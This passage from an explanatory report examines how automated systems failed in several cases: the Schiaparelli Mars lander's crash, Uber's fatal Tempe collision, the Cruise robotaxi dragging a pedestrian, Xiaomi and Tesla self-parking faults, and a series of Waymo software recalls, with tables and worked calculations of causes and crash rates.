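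At 14:45:23 Universal Time, the lander deployed its parachute at about twice the speed of sound. As the parachute filled, the lander swung so violently that its rotation rate exceeded the range of its only inertial unit. The unit set a flag to show that it had saturated. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were rotating steadily in one direction at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees. The lander was soon hanging almost straight beneath its parachute, but the computer's estimate placed it nearly upside down.

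The engineers believed the flag lasted only 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, for example, that would add an error of about two degrees, whereas an error of 165 degrees would take more than a second to build up. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when the supplier delivered the unit.

The error had no visible effect until the radar came on at 14:46:19. The radar correctly measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To convert this distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine is 1 when the lander hangs straight down, so the altitude equals the distance. At a tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is about -0.97, which turns a distance of four kilometres into an altitude of -3.9 kilometres, below the surface.

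For more than five seconds, the software detected a mismatch between the radar data and the estimate from the inertial unit. Its designers had expected any mismatch to come from the radar. They also reasoned that a landing was impossible without radar, so they made the software use the radar data anyway after a time limit. The software had no rule for checking the orientation estimate, and at 14:46:46 it started to combine a correct radar distance with an impossible tilt.

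The lander released its parachute three seconds later because the computed altitude was below the limit for release. Its engines started at 14:46:51 and should have run for about 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. But the software was set to switch them off when the lander's combined energy of height and motion fell below a threshold, and the large negative computed altitude met this condition at once. The engines stopped after three seconds. Schiaparelli fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres an hour.

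The inertial unit showed no sign of a malfunction, so this was a performance limitation rather than a sensor fault. Simple checks would have exposed the error. The inquiry recommended checking that the altitude is not negative and does not change from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second. The radar echoes were also evidence against the computed orientation, since an upside-down lander would have pointed its radar at the sky. The inquiry thought the software could have used the radar to work out the tilt, and that the lander might still have landed safely.

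The designers had not prepared for saturation because their simulations underestimated the parachute's motion. When NASA's specialists simulated the descent after the crash with a more detailed model, the rotation exceeded the unit's range in many runs. Tolker-Nielsen adds that with a 15-millisecond flag the landing would probably have succeeded, and that the other weaknesses would then probably never have been discovered. A successful landing would therefore have been poor evidence that the design was sound.

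The inquiry could be this precise because Schiaparelli transmitted data to an orbiting spacecraft throughout its descent instead of only storing it on board. ESA intended to apply the recommendations to its next Mars landing, then planned for 2020, but later postponed that mission, so the recommendations have not yet been tested on Mars.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its sensors had first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres ahead. The main account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National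 Transportation Safety Board, which used the car's own data to reconstruct how the software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Next lane and stationary in turn |
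| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It then had only the current location and an assumption about how that type of object usually moves. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even without a correct classification, a record of her positions would have shown an object moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane.

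Keeping that record would probably have been enough to avoid the collision. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 miles per hour and was about 48 metres away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up, but the car could still have stopped in roughly 42 metres.

When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed emergency braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. Uber included this delay because it was concerned that false detections would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not alert the operator during that second. If the crash was still avoidable afterwards, the car was meant to brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, as in this case, it was meant only to sound an alarm and slow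 down gradually. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Eliminating the one-second delay would have made little difference, because Uber limited how hard the system could brake. If the car had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit at about 35 miles per hour. Police calculated that the car could brake much harder on that road, at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. Immediate braking at that rate would have almost stopped the car in the remaining 22 metres.

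The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are encouraging, but they come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly.

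That left the operator as the main safeguard. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before impact, the last time from six seconds until one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information about the system, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

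The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. These findings are a fair account of the final seconds, but they understate Uber's part in them. Uber's main safeguard depended on the operator's sustained attention, yet the board itself describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog's *report ubers software flaws led to fatal crash* (2019).

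After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving and went back to having two people in each car.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

In the fifth case, the vehicle detected the pedestrian correctly before it hit her. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to analyse the accident, found that the taxi had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. The taxi steered to the right and braked hard but could not avoid her.

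The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it, and it needed only to stay there. After a collision, its software chose between staying in place and pulling over to avoid blocking traffic, depending on factors such as the position and severity of the impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified this frontal collision as a sideways one and therefore chose to pull over.

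An error in the robotaxi's map data also contributed. The vehicle was already in the outermost lane and had no reason to pull over any further, but the error kept the software from recognising this. Cruise reported this finding by Exponent in January 2024 but had not mentioned it in the recall report two months earlier.

The robotaxi dragged the woman for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The software allowed it to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. According to Luu's detailed notes on a law firm's investigation for Cruise, one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg and therefore turning at a different speed from the others. The software mistook this difference for a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car early, which limited the harm.

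The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian until it hit her, so there was good reason to establish where she was before it moved again, and a check at that point could have caught the error. Cruise describes no such check in either document. The problem resembles the one with the restart rule in Washington. Standing still was safer while nobody knew where the person was, but the machine could move without that information.

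On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 copies of the software and issued an update that, it said, would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet of 950 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, that would be between once in 15 weeks and once in about three years. The more frequent end of the range fits experience better. Luu notes that the accident was the first to injure a pedestrian in a little over five million miles of driving. The chance of such a collision within five million miles is about 39% if the rate is one per 10 million miles, but about 5% if it is one per 100 million.

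This case also shows that what is known about an accident can depend on who controls the recordings. Uber also supplied the data on its own crash, but the NTSB checked them against separate records from Volvo's control units and found that the two agreed. For the San Francisco accident, the published account of the software error comes from Cruise and the firm it hired. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff who met officials that day played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it, but poor internet connections disrupted three of the meetings and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission.

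The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead the regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors but none of the officials, so its conclusion about the meetings rests mainly on one side's evidence. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The time people had to step in

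| Case | Where the error entered | Check that could have caught it | Why it did not | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Faulty angle-of-attack sensor | Comparison with the second sensor | MCAS used one sensor at a time | MCAS compares both sensors |
| Qantas 72 | False spikes from one of three units | Filter that held the last good value | It accepted the first reading after 1.2 seconds as valid | No holding period; unsteady units excluded |
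| Schiaparelli | Saturated inertial unit | Comparison of radar and inertial data | Designers expected only the radar to be wrong | ESA recommended plausibility checks |
| Uber | Unstable classification of a pedestrian | Record of her earlier positions | Software discarded it at each new classification | Software keeps the record |
| Cruise | Frontal impact classified as sideways | Locating the pedestrian before moving | Cruise describes no such check | Car remains stationary after such an impact |

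Four of the five designs also had people who might have stepped in. Nobody could do so on Schiaparelli, because the whole descent was meant to last six minutes and a radio signal took longer than that to reach Earth. Cruise's remote staff could connect to a stopped car, but the robotaxi had already moved one or two car lengths by the time they did. Uber's operator had more than five seconds when she might have seen Herzberg, but only 0.2 seconds to react after the alarm.

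The Qantas pilots had two minutes between the first spikes and the first dive, and could have prevented the dive by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit. But their displays showed a stream of other messages, none with an instruction to do this, and they had no reason to connect the false warnings with the flight controls. The ATSB did not think it reasonable to expect them to find the right switch in time. The same unit had failed in the same way on a flight in September 2006. That crew took 30 minutes to switch it off, but the aircraft did not dive.

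Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure that told pilots which switches to use. On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 had the same failure. The pilots cut off the dangerous part of the unit's false data within 28 seconds, and the aircraft stayed level. The procedure did not stop the rest of the false data, so Airbus revised it the following week.

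## Automatic parking: recalls and defect investigations

Self-parking cars move slowly and mostly damage bumpers, so accident boards seldom investigate their failures. The public learns about them from owners' complaints, regulators' investigations and recall reports. The cars record far more, but manufacturers keep most of the data private. This limits what anyone can conclude from the two best-documented cases, a Xiaomi fault that affected dozens of cars within a day and a Tesla feature that US regulators investigated for 15 months.

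### Dozens of collisions within a day

On 14 November 2024, Xiaomi SU7 electric cars in several parts of China hit pillars and walls while parking themselves. Wang (2024), in *Xiaomi's ceiling-level automatic parking has also crashed*, reported that more than 70 owners had registered accidents between noon that day and early the next morning. In almost every case the system had failed to recognise a pillar or a wall, and the worst impacts knocked off the rear bumper. Pandaily's *Xiaomi Recalls 31k SU7 EVs Due to Autonomous Parking Malfunction* adds that some cars hit other vehicles. Xiao (2024), in *Xiaomi SU7 Owners Report Parking System Bug*, puts the first collisions in the evening rather than at noon. On either account, the collisions all happened in less than a day. All the owners had the Standard version.

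One of them, Sun Peng from Beijing, told Xiao that he had used automatic parking in the same space more than a hundred times since April. Xiaomi sent the cars new software on 30 October, and he parked with it more than ten times before the collision on 14 November. The repair cost 12,000 yuan (about $1,655), which Xiaomi reimbursed.

Sun's account makes two simple explanations unlikely. His car had parked in that space for months, so its sensors could handle the pillar, and the new software had worked for two weeks, so the update alone cannot explain why the car failed that day. A sensor in his car could still have broken that day, but sensors in dozens of cars in different garages would not have broken at the same time. If ten cars each failed independently on a random day in the 15 days after the update, the chance of all ten failing on the same day would be about one in 38 billion.

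The owners found each other because of the shared date, and someone whose car had hit a wall in October had little reason to join their group. The group's records therefore exaggerate the clustering, but this cannot explain why 70 people reported the same thing happening on one day.

The cause must have been something the cars had in common that changed on 14 November. Xiaomi later located the fault in an online service that all of them used. This was a common-cause failure, and more sensors on each car might not have helped if all their data had passed through the same faulty step.

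### Readings that are 0.4 seconds old

Xiaomi blamed an occasional failure of time synchronisation in its cloud service, according to CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi recalls over 30,000 SU7 sedans due to faulty smart parking system* (2025). China's market regulator blamed a "software strategy" problem that disrupted the timing and impaired the detection of static obstacles, according to Shen's summary of its notice in *Xiaomi Automobile recalls 31,000 SU7s for first time*. Xiaomi did not publish the size of the timing error or explain how it kept the car from detecting a pillar.

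A parking system's cameras, ultrasonic sensors and wheel sensors take readings at different moments, and its computer labels each reading with a time. To work out where a pillar is now, the computer has to combine readings from the same moment and allow for how far the car has moved since. If the clocks disagree, the computer can treat an old reading as a new one.

Suppose a car is reversing towards a pillar at one metre per second, and its computer treats readings that are 0.4 seconds old as current. The car moves 0.4 metres in that time, so the pillar is that much nearer than the computer's estimate. The computer is set to stop the car 0.3 metres from the pillar by braking at one metre per second squared. Stopping takes half a metre at that rate, so braking starts when the estimated distance is 0.8 metres. The real distance is then only 0.4 metres, and the car hits the pillar at about 0.45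 metres per second while still braking.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the same car would stop ten centimetres from the pillar, and the owner might notice nothing. The safety margin absorbs any delay up to 0.3 seconds, which hides a timing fault until it is large enough to cause a collision. According to Wang, Xiaomi's cars can search underground garages for a space at up to 23 kilometres per hour, and at that speed a car travels 2.6 metres in 0.4 seconds.

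A timing error could also have made the system miss the pillar rather than misjudge its distance. If the perception software accepts an obstacle only when two sensors place it in the same spot, readings from different moments may fail to match, and the software may discard both. The owners' reports fit this explanation slightly better, since they describe pillars that the system did not recognise, but the damage to the bumper would look the same in either case.

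Four days after the collisions, Xiaomi told customers that its parking system also works without a network connection. This can be consistent with blaming a cloud service, because an offline car may rely on its own clock, while a connected car uses whatever time the service supplies. Losing a source of data is often safer than receiving false data from it, because software can easily detect that data has stopped arriving.

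The car could have caught the error before moving by comparing the supplied time with its own clock and refusing to park if the two disagreed. A second defence would have been an ultrasonic sensor that could trigger the brakes without waiting for a match with other sensors. Xiaomi first took measures in the cloud service and then added what it called redundant protection to the parking software. It reported that two months of testing had confirmed that the remedy worked, but the public accounts contain no test results.

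Late data can also affect a human driver. In September 2024 Tesla reported a recall of 27,185 Cybertrucks because the rear-view image could appear late after the driver shifted into reverse (Justia, *TESLA CYBERTRUCK 2024*, 2024). A driver waiting for the image knows it is missing, but a parking computer gets no such warning if an old reading arrives with a plausible timestamp.

### What the Xiaomi figures count

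On 24 January 2025 Xiaomi recalled 30,931 SU7 Standard cars built between 6 February and 26 November 2024, including some test cars from before the model went on sale. *Xiaomi announces first SU7 recall over parking assist glitch* (McDee, 2025) reports that the company had received 255 complaints by then. EVMagz gives the same number of complaints and attributes it to Xiaomi's answers to customers' questions.

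The 255 complaints are consistent with the earlier count of 70 owners. Owners compiled the earlier count themselves within two weeks of the accidents. The figure of 255 came from Xiaomi two months later and would include people who never joined the owners' group. It may also include repeated complaints and parking attempts that went wrong without a collision. The true number of collisions is probably between 70 and 255, unless many owners paid for a repair and told nobody.

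The complaints amount to 0.8% of the 30,931 recalled cars, but most of those cars were probably standing still or being parked by a person that night, so the risk of hitting something was likely higher for a car parking itself. If 1,000 cars tried to park themselves while the fault was active, roughly one attempt in four led to a complaint, compared with one in 40 if 10,000 did. Xiaomi presumably has the number of attempts but has not published it.

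The remedy was a remote software update. Some customers asked why this counted as a recall. According to SMM's *Xiaomi EV recalls over 30,000 SU7 EVs via OTA update* (2025), Xiaomi answered that it had followed the recall procedure and registered the problem with the regulator for transparency and compliance. Xiaomi did the same in September 2025, when it recalled about 117,000 SU7s to update their driver-assistance software, according to Caixin Global's *Xiaomi recalls 117000 SU7 EVs in China over driver assistance safety risks* (2025).

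### Tesla's Actually Smart Summon

A Tesla feature called Actually Smart Summon drives an empty car through a car park to its owner, who supervises it from a phone and can stop it by releasing a button in the app. Tesla classes it as Level 2, meaning driver assistance that a person must watch throughout. On 6 January 2025 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation based on one complaint and at least three media reports. In all four cases, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025), the car had failed to detect a post or a parked vehicle. NHTSA also had 12 complaints about similar crashes with an earlier version of the feature.

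The investigation covered about 2,585,000 cars and closed on 3 April 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, with no injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, adjacent parked vehicles and short bollards. This typically happened early in a session, possibly because a car that starts up beside a bollard hasn't stored its position from driving past it and depends on what its cameras can see from there.

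The early crashes also show a weakness in relying on the user to stop the car. Suppose a car reverses at one metre per second towards a post one metre away. If the user needs a second to notice the danger and release the button, and the phone connection adds 0.3 seconds, the car would need 1.3 metres before it began to brake, so it would hit the post however attentive the user was. NHTSA knew of several crashes in which users alleged that they had too little time to react, and it found that the app did not give them a complete view around the car.

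In another crash, a car hit a gate arm that blocked a garage's exit lane. The user did not stop the car, and the agency's published findings do not establish whether the user had time to do so.

### Snow on the cameras

In two crashes, Summon drove a car through a snowy car park with snow partly or fully covering the forward-facing cameras. The system did not detect the blockage, and both cars hit unoccupied parked vehicles. The app showed the users the obstructed camera image, but neither stopped the car.

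The users had the evidence on their screens, but someone who sees snow in one picture does not necessarily know which cameras the car needs, and may reasonably assume that a car with blocked cameras would not set off. Users needed a warning from the app instead of an image they had to interpret.

A blocked camera is hard to detect because it passes electrical self-tests and still delivers a picture. The software has to infer the blockage from the image, where it can look for areas without detail or areas that stay the same while the car moves. The second check doesn't work until the car has started moving.

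Tesla released six updates during the investigation:

| Released in 2025 | What the update changed |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Switched off an additional blockage detector in some settings, including indoors and near closed garage doors |
| 15 January | Improved the detection of blocked cameras |
| 20 January | Made the visibility checks for the front cameras stricter, to miss fewer cases of snow and condensation |
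| 30 January | Added visibility requirements for the same purpose |
| 6 February | Introduced a new neural network that estimates which space is occupied, mainly to improve the response to moving gates |
| 20 November | Added object detections from a separate neural network |

The first row comes from a more detailed list in the investigation's public file at NHTSA. In its closing document, the agency describes both 15 January updates as improvements to blockage detection, although one of them turned a detector off in certain places. Both descriptions could be accurate if that detector had been raising false alarms. A closed garage door might trigger one because it can fill the image with one plain surface, much as snow does.

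Tesla was therefore adjusting the trade-off between missed and false detections. When the car is parked and empty, a missed detection is much worse than a false one. If the software wrongly concludes that a camera is blocked, the car stays where it is and the owner has to walk to it. If it misses a real blockage, the car drives with its view ahead blocked. This is a good reason for a strict setting, but commercial pressure favors a looser one, since owners may value the feature most in bad weather.

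Tesla recalled cars with one type of computer because the neural network that detects blocked cameras ran on the door-pillar cameras only if the driver had switched on the "Full Self-Driving" system. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, a United Nations steering regulation requires such cars to alert the driver and prevent lane changes when a camera is blocked.

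### Low frequency, low severity

The agency closed the Summon investigation because incidents were rare and minor, but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that the agency determined that the updates adequately addressed the problems. That claim goes further than the closing document, which describes the updates but does not compare crash rates before and after them.

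In *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for that comparison, seeking the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update, along with weekly session counts and when each user released the button relative to the impact. Tesla wanted much of its response kept secret. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) seeks confidentiality "in perpetuity" for the number and duration of sessions, arguing that competitors would profit from the information. Tesla made similar requests for its own assessment of the alleged defect in March 2025 and for its testing methods in April. The agency may well have based its decision on exact figures, but it published only that there had been "millions" of sessions, of which a fraction of 1% led to an incident.

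Outsiders also do not know how many crashes went unreported. When the investigation opened, Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the federal crash-reporting order. That order covers publicly accessible roads, while Tesla intends the feature for car parks and private property, so the lack of reports does not prove that Tesla broke the rules. After the agency demanded data, Tesla disclosed 82 of the 97 crashes in the final count. Tesla's own records may also be incomplete, because an owner who scrapes a bollard may tell nobody and a gentle bump may not register as a crash in the car's data.

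The crash rate depends on both unknowns. It equals the 97 known crashes, divided by the share of crashes that came to light, divided by the number of sessions. Under various assumptions, this gives the following number of crashes per million sessions:

| Share of crashes known | 2 million sessions | 5 million sessions | 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | 19 | 10 |
| Half | 97 | 39 | 19 |
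| One in ten | 485 | 194 | 97 |

Every rate in the table is a small fraction of 1%, so the agency's statement holds in all nine cases, but the highest rate is 50 times the lowest. Somebody who summons a car 100 times a year would have a 0.1% chance of a crash that year at the lowest rate and an almost 5% chance at the highest. Even an exact rate would not show whether Summon crashes more often than its users do, because nobody has published a comparable figure for people who move the same cars themselves.

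The finding of low severity is more secure. People are much more likely to report an injury than a scratch, so the missing crashes are probably minor ones. Still, with no injuries in 97 crashes, the true injury rate could be as high as 3% of crashes, at 95% confidence. We also can't infer much from these crashes about how a car would respond to a child behind it. The agency found no reported incident involving a pedestrian or cyclist, which could mean that the system detects people well or that people usually get out of the way.

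Xiaomi's case ended in a recall and Tesla's did not. Accident rates partly support the different outcomes, since Xiaomi had at least 70 accidents among 30,931 cars, about 60 times as many per car as Tesla's 97 crashes among 2.6 million. But this comparison doesn't account for how often owners used each feature. Both companies also used a remote software update as the remedy, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of how many parking systems needed repair. The Summon decision doesn't apply to Tesla's driving system in poor visibility, which the same agency is investigating separately.

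### The car in the pond

On 6 December 2025, an empty Xiaomi SU7 drove into the edge of a pond while parking itself. *Xiaomi EV rolls into pond during driverless self-parking* (My Anh, 2025) describes a video of the incident. Two people step aside, and the car reverses slowly, turns towards the water and moves forwards until its front end touches the surface. The two people run back but cannot prevent it.

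Kanchwala (2025), in *Xiaomi SU7's Epic Auto Parking Fail Caught On Video!*, states as fact that the system mistook the pond's glossy surface for tarmac. My Anh reports a similar explanation only as a suggestion from commentators, which is all the evidence supports. The explanation is plausible because still water can reflect light and sound away from a sensor, and nothing sticks up from it for an obstacle detector to find. If it is correct, the software made the same mistake as the restart rule in Washington and treated the absence of an obstacle as permission to move. A parking system also needs evidence that there is solid ground ahead. But the video would look the same if the car had detected the edge of the pond and then planned its path badly.

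Commenters on the video disagreed about who was to blame. Some criticised the owner for using self-parking next to open water, and others pointed out that the site was unusual and that drivers remain responsible when they use assistance features. Wang notes that Chinese regulations also hold the driver responsible, because they treat the smart driving features available to consumers as Level 2 assistance. Other commenters asked who would pay if the water had damaged the battery.

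Holding the driver responsible makes most sense if the driver could have known the system's limits and stopped the car in time. An owner can reasonably know not to try self-parking beside a pond, but it is harder to know which less obvious places are unsuitable, especially when the software changes. Xiaomi had updated its parking functions only ten days earlier. The company could protect owners from such misjudgements by restricting the feature to marked parking spaces, but this would make it less useful. The legally responsible party also does not always pay. After the November 2024 collisions, Xiaomi offered to cover all the repairs, although the rules made the drivers responsible.

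Some incidents may have had nothing to do with the sensors. In October 2025 a parked Xiaomi SU7 began to move, apparently by itself. The company's engineers concluded that the car had received a valid remote parking command from the owner's phone and that every system was working correctly. If they were right, better perception would not have prevented the movement, but their conclusion rests on the company's own inspection.

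A parking system can also fail harmlessly. On 4 August 2026, an SU7 Ultra owned by Wang Teng, a former marketing manager at Xiaomi, repeatedly failed to park itself in an underground garage, and the driver finally parked it by hand. 凤凰网科技's *王腾自述SU7 Ultra自动泊车遇故障* (2026) mentions no damage. The failure took up a few minutes, whereas a car that fails to detect a pillar and keeps moving can damage its bumper. Xiaomi's staff contacted Wang the next morning and retrieved data on the attempt from the company's servers. Wang may have received unusual attention as a former manager, but the response shows that Xiaomi can examine a failed attempt even when the car has hit nothing.

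## Robotaxi recall reports

A vehicle maker in the United States that finds a safety defect in its product has to file a recall report with NHTSA, which publishes it. For a robotaxi, the defective product is usually software, so a recall rarely sends a car to a workshop. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns all its cars and updates them itself, often before it files. Its recalls from February 2024 to November 2026 show where one company's errors arose as its fleet grew:

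| Filed | Cars | Events reported | Where the error arose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2024 | 444 | 2 collisions with a towed pickup | Prediction | Software |
| 10 June 2024 | 672 | 1 collision with a utility pole | Estimated cost of contact; map | Software and map |
| 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with chains and gates | Detection or response | Software |
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations for passing school buses | Prediction, then choice of action | Software |
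| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 flooded road | Choice of action | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy still in development at filing |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | Detection, choice of action or both | Freeway halt, then software |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Detection and choice of action | Freeway halt; final remedy in development |
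| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision at a junction directed by police | Probably memory of an instruction | Software |

No published cause in this list involves a broken sensor, so these are performance limitations.

Accounts of the November recalls disagree about the number of cars. The Machine Record repeats a figure of 3,871, but that is the count for the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for each November recall, which covered fifth- and sixth-generation cars. The figures also don't always describe the fleet on the filing date. The May 2025 report, for instance, counts the 1,212 cars that had run software from before 7 November 2024. Since the totals grew tenfold in under three years, a rise in events does not by itself mean that individual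 cars got worse.

### Wrong predictions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it sat at an angle and partly blocked the next lane. A Waymo car approaching in that lane mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo reports that both collisions were at low speed and caused no injuries, and describes the configuration as "exceptionally rare".

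That may well be true, but it did not help the second car. Two cars with the same software will probably make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently. The 2026 clusters fit this pattern, with five cars entering construction zones on one day and seven on another. Shared software also has an advantage, because the operator can warn the whole fleet after one failure if it recognises that failure quickly enough.

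Waymo gave its fullest explanation of a recall's cause in the school-bus recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A driver who stops for a school bus has to wait until its red lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds back. Waymo's cars also had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The two rules did not conflict until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated every car so that staying stopped took priority. No collision had occurred.

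Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after that. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. According to The Robot Report, the city's school district had already complained that five passings happened after Waymo promised that updates would fix the problem. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service in school districts. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026).

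Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the update, but this doesn't prove that the update failed, because the two periods differ in length. The behaviour lasted eight weeks before the update was complete, and the query came almost a year later. If 20 incidents had occurred in those eight weeks and 21 in the 50 weeks that followed, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by 83%. Outsiders cannot make this calculation with real figures because NHTSA has withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo told the same site's sources that it had received no citations since March.

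Waymo's report may help explain why some incidents continued. The company's engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of passing, which suggests that cars had also passed buses before the August release, for other reasons. Fixing the fault would not have removed those other causes.

### A pole, chains and gates

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once. The pole stood within the road's boundaries with no "hard road edge" in the map separating it from the driveable surface, and the car's perception system gave it a low damage score. The pole was also in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby made the car steer away.

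Waymo does not define the damage score. The score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with an object would do, so that the car doesn't have to brake for a plastic bag. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 100 to hitting a wall, 1 to hitting a bag and 5 to changing course. If it scores a pole like a bag, hitting the pole gets a lower penalty than steering around it. A better camera would not correct this error if the existing one had already detected the pole.

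The map lacked the road edge that would have served as a second barrier. Waymo corrected both the software and the map within 16 days. Correcting the map alone would have protected the cars only from properly mapped poles.

The collisions with chains and gates are harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them either to how the cars detected the object or to how they responded to it, without dividing the 16 cases between the two. Better perception would help a car that missed a thin chain, but a car that detected the chain and drove on needed a different rule. The last collision, on 11 December 2024, happened while Waymo was still releasing the remedy to its cars, and the report does not identify that car's software version. Waymo claims that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no rates.

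### Driving into detected water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) limits the defect to faster roads, possibly because the designers were reluctant to stop a car in fast traffic. Slowing down is a reasonable response to many uncertain hazards because it gives the car time for a closer look, but it doesn't make deep water safe to cross, so the car also needed a rule for when to stop.

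Waymo did not have such a rule ready. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA asked it to supply the missing description of that remedy.

Narrowing the operating conditions in this way is fast, and it can work before anyone understands the cause. Its success depends on how reliably the operator can recognise the excluded conditions. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because freeways are marked on the map, but a ban on roads that might flood depends on weather data and local knowledge, and water can collect on a road nobody thought to exclude. Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere, since a trip that avoids the freeway takes streets with more junctions and pedestrians.

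### Construction zones and closed lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. The roadworks were planned, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction.

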